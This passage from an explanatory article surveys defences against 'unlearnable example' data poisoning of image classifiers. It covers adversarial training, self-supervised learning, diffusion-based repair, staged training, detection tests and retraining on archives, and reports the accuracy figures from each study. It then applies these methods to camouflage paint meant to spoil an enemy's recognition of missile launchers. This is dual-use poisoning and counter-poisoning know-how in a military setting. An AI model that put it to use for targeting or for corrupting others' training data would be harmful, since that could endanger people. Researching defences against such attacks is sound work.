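*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple argument for why the noise fails against adversarial training, in which the trainer perturbs each picture to raise the model's loss as much as possible. Suppose the poisoner can change each pixel by at most r, and the trainer's limit is r or higher. The trainer could then subtract the noise and restore the clean picture. The worst perturbation must raise the loss at least as far as that one does, so the loss in training can't fall below the loss on the clean picture, and the noise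 cannot suppress learning.

The poisoner's answer is to use a higher limit than the trainer. Fu and colleagues compute robust error-minimizing noise by adding a third step to the min-min method:

min over θ of the average of [ min over δ of max over a of L(f_θ(x + δ + a), y) ]

Here a is the perturbation that the trainer would add. The algorithm looks for noise that keeps the loss low even when the trainer chooses the perturbation that raises it most. It also averages over random crops and flips, because these routine operations otherwise made the noise ineffective. With the noise limited to 8/255 and the trainer's perturbation to 4/255, accuracy under adversarial training stayed at 34.45% in the comparison above. But greyscale and JPEG compression restored it to 80.04%, so noise designed to withstand adversarial training gave little protection against them.

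Zhu and colleagues held ordinary error-minimizing noise at 8/255 and varied the limit on the perturbations the trainer adds during adversarial training. At a limit of 2/255, adversarial training had no effect, and accuracy was 10.13%. Accuracy rose to 69.92% at 4/255, peaked at 76.53% at 6/255, and fell to 61.70% at 16/255. Large perturbations damage the content of the pictures as well as the noise, so the trainer can't keep raising the limit until every poison fails. Zhu and colleagues also proved that if the pictures have enough pixels, a class-wise pattern four times as strong as the trainer's limit can keep the classes linearly separable whatever the trainer adds within that limit.

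The one-pixel shortcut shows the same weakness. It changes one pixel in each image by far more than 4/255, and a network trained adversarially on those images reached only 20.10% accuracy, lower than with ordinary training.

Adversarial training is slow because the algorithm has to search for a new perturbation of every picture at every step. Zhu and colleagues generated the perturbations more than three times as fast by using a network with only two layers, and combined them with strong random cropping and colour changes. This raised accuracy under error-minimizing noise from about 10% to 88.01%, but accuracy under error-maximizing noise reached only 61.19%.

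### Learning without the labels, or from other pictures

Most poisons connect a pattern to a label, so a network first trained without labels, through self-supervised learning, is harder to poison. The algorithm makes two randomly cropped and recoloured versions of each picture and trains the network to give both versions similar features. Noise that doesn't survive cropping and recolouring is useless for this task, so the network doesn't learn it. The collector then trains a simple classifier to connect the features to the labels.

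Error-minimizing noise and its robust version had almost no effect on this procedure. Some poisons are designed specifically against self-supervised learning, but the one that Huang, Styborski and colleagues tested barely affected ordinary training, which still reached 93.59% accuracy. IRP works against both kinds of training, and kept the accuracy of four self-supervised methods between 7.82% and 11.6% on the ImageNet subset.

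Another approach uses clean pictures from elsewhere to repair the poisoned ones. Jiang and colleagues trained a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove random noise, on 10,000 unlabelled clean images. They then added enough random noise to each poisoned picture to mask the perturbation, and had the model remove both. The algorithm keeps the result close to the poisoned picture because the poisoned picture looks almost the same as the clean original. A classifier trained on the repaired pictures reached 93.1% accuracy when the poison was sample-wise error-minimizing noise and 94.0% when it was the class-wise form.

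The clean images used to train the generator didn't need to show the same things as the images being repaired. When Jiang and colleagues trained it only on house numbers and used it to repair CIFAR-10, accuracy reached 89.3%. On the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, accuracy was lower, at 52.9%, compared with 14.8% without repair and 78.8% for clean training. An army with millions of clean frames of other vehicles would have far better material for training the generator than house numbers.

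### Interrupting the shortcut

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, used the fact that networks often learn some real content before they start relying on the shortcut. In their test on CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images rose for about three passes through the poisoned data and then dropped sharply.

They also found that the early layers matter most. They took the first half of a network trained on clean images, froze it, and trained the rest on poisoned data. They then did the same with the last half. The network with clean early layers did better, because early layers that respond to noise pass a misleading signal to the later layers.

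Dang and colleagues' method, progressive staged training, detects when the network switches to learning from the noise. A network that relies on such a shortcut groups its training images into unusually tight, well-separated clusters, so the algorithm measures the clustering after each pass through the data. If the clustering is too strong, the algorithm returns to the previous checkpoint and slows learning in the early layers. With the setting they used for CIFAR-10, a single detection would sharply slow learning in roughly the first half of a 20-layer network. With gentler settings, the first detection affects fewer layers, and later ones extend the slowdown to deeper layers.

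Dang and colleagues compared the accuracy and running time of several countermeasures, averaged over six networks. One of them, UEraser, heavily distorts the pictures during training. The running times in the table are the hours needed for countering error-minimizing noise on eight graphics processors.

| Training method | Clean data | Error-minimizing | One-pixel | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.20% | 21.50% | 22.42% | 0.7 |
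| Adversarial | 77.96% | 78.65% | 30.49% | 5.3 |
| Jiang and colleagues' repair | – | 81.13% | 70.71% | 2.2 |
| UEraser | – | 84.60% | 65.62% | 1.5 |
| Staged, with colour changes and fine-tuning | 93.25% | 88.53% | 67.68% | 3.6 |

Results varied widely between the networks in these averages. Adversarial training on clean data gave 88.23% with ResNet-18 but only 44.03% with DenseNet-121. Repair also did worse here than in Jiang and colleagues' own tests, with 81.51% for ResNet-18 compared with 93.1%.

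An army that has already paid to collect and label the images can accept training that takes two to seven times as long. Losing accuracy is a bigger concern when only a few images are poisoned. Staged training lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.15% to 81.04% when 20% of the images carried robust error-minimizing noise, but raised it from 83.90% to 92.86% when 80% carried ordinary error-minimizing noise. The enemy should therefore compare results with and without a countermeasure, which requires clean test images.

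### Noticing that something is wrong

Zhu and colleagues found that testing on held-out images from the same collection also fails to expose four poisons besides error-minimizing noise. With autoregressive noise, for example, accuracy was 99.98% on poisoned held-out images and 13.63% on clean ones. Taking a larger sample from the same collection, or splitting it differently, would not reveal the problem.

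The collecting side can test its data for the shortcut. Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer network, too simple to recognise much in ordinary photographs, on clean and poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. It fitted 57.33% of the clean version and more than 97% of every poisoned one, so they treated any score above 70% as a sign of poisoning. Their second test trains a network on pictures made much brighter or darker, then checks it on held-out pictures of normal brightness. The brightness change ruins accuracy if the network learned real content but hardly affects it if the network learned the noise.

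Both tests assess a collection as a whole. The brightness test reliably detected poison when 60% of the images were poisoned, but at 20% it missed four of the five poisons. If only one rare type of launcher carried a pattern, the poisoned share would be far below 20%. The enemy could test each class separately by checking whether a very simple network can tell the launcher from everything else, but such a test might also flag an unpoisoned vehicle with an unusual shape or colour.

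The enemy can check its model more directly by testing it on trusted images, which are pictures of the vehicle that the staging side could not have prepared. These could be photographs from an agent, a leaked factory picture or footage of a wreck with its paint burned off. Twenty varied photographs would be enough to expose a serious failure, even if they were far too few to train on. A model that correctly recognises 95% of bare launchers would miss five or more out of 20 only about once in 400 tests, while a model that recognises 30% would miss about 14.

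Where no trusted photograph exists, the enemy can build a three-dimensional model of the launcher, render it in plain paint and test the daylight model on the resulting pictures. A poor score on this test alone would be ambiguous, because synthetic pictures differ from real ones. The enemy can also compare the daylight model's detections with those of a thermal or radar model run on images of the same place. If the radar model regularly detects launchers that the daylight model misses, something is wrong with the daylight model.

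### Retraining the archive

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested how much a trainer gains by keeping altered pictures. They used two releases of the face-protection tool Fawkes and a similar tool called LowKey on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. An ordinary recogniser had an error rate between 55% and 77% for people who had altered all their training pictures, and 8% for everyone else.

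One strategy was to wait for a model that the protection tools could not fool. The second release of Fawkes caused a 100% error rate in the recogniser it targeted, but it failed against MagFace, a recogniser published a month before the release. LowKey worked against MagFace but not against a version of CLIP, OpenAI's general image model, that the researchers had fine-tuned on faces. Neither model had any special protection against the tools.

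Updating the Fawkes software didn't protect people who had used the old version. When half of a person's pictures were altered with the first version and half with the second, the targeted recogniser's error rate fell from 100% to 6%. An army that improves its pattern after a few years has the same problem, since the enemy still has every picture it collected of the old pattern.

A trainer who has the software doesn't need to wait. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues altered the pictures of half the celebrities, then trained the recogniser on both altered and unaltered pictures of the same people. The recogniser's error rate for people who used the software fell to the normal level. They also trained a detector on pictures of 25 people, and it identified altered pictures of 20 others with 99.8% precision and recall.

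Resistance to poison need not lower everyday accuracy. The researchers ran the most accurate recogniser first and used the resistant one only when the first had low confidence, which happened for fewer than 2% of clean images.

These face tools shift a person's features towards something else instead of supplying an easy shortcut, so their error rates don't transfer directly to unlearnable examples. But unlearnable examples have followed the same course. Adversarial training defeated the 2021 noise, Fu and colleagues designed a noise that resists adversarial training, and compression then defeated the new noise. Anyone who stored pictures with the 2021 noise can train on them today. An army also can't test its pattern against the enemy's next model, and unlike Fawkes users, it can't keep the pattern off the pictures the enemy studies.

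### Patterns painted on the vehicle

No published test appears to apply these countermeasures to a physical pattern, but how they work gives some indication of which would still help.

A painted pattern coarse and strong enough to be visible from a drone would probably also survive JPEG compression. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, compression restored accuracy to 85.24% for fine error-minimizing noise but only 67.11% for a pattern of 16 flat blocks. Converting the images to greyscale would remove a difference between red and green paint of equal brightness, but not one between light and dark paint. A tint like DUNE's is easy to imitate with paint, though changes in sunlight and camera settings could easily alter the colours more than the tint does.

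Adversarial training would do even less. Dark stripes can differ from light paint by 100 brightness levels, while adversarial training usually allows for changes of up to four. Raising that limit enough to erase the stripes would also erase the hull. Repair with a diffusion model has a similar problem, because the algorithm is designed to keep its output close to the input picture, which plainly shows the paint.

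Self-supervised learning should help somewhat. Its random recolouring weakens patterns that depend on exact shades, and the network learns features of the hull as well as the paint. But the paint stays on the vehicle in every crop that shows it, so the final classifier could still rely on it unless the enemy has some clean examples. Pretraining and staged training look more promising, since neither requires the pattern to be faint. A pretrained network already recognises wheels and barrels, whatever their colour. Pretraining does not fully solve the problem, though, because the pretrained network in the Waterbirds experiment still made many mistakes when the background was misleading.

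Because paint is visible, an analyst can also notice that every launcher has the same stripes, then have software mark the hull in each frame and replace its colours at random. The stripes then no longer predict the label, so the model has to learn from the outline, wheels and launch tubes. This kind of targeted recolouring is hardly an option against digital noise. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did something similar with altered and unaltered faces, but here the enemy has to make the stripe-free images itself.

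Recolouring fails where the covering also hides the vehicle's shape. If panels conceal the wheels and launch tubes in every frame, no change in training can recover them from those frames. But the staging side is then relying on concealment, and the enemy can learn what is underneath from only a few sightings of the launcher without its panels.
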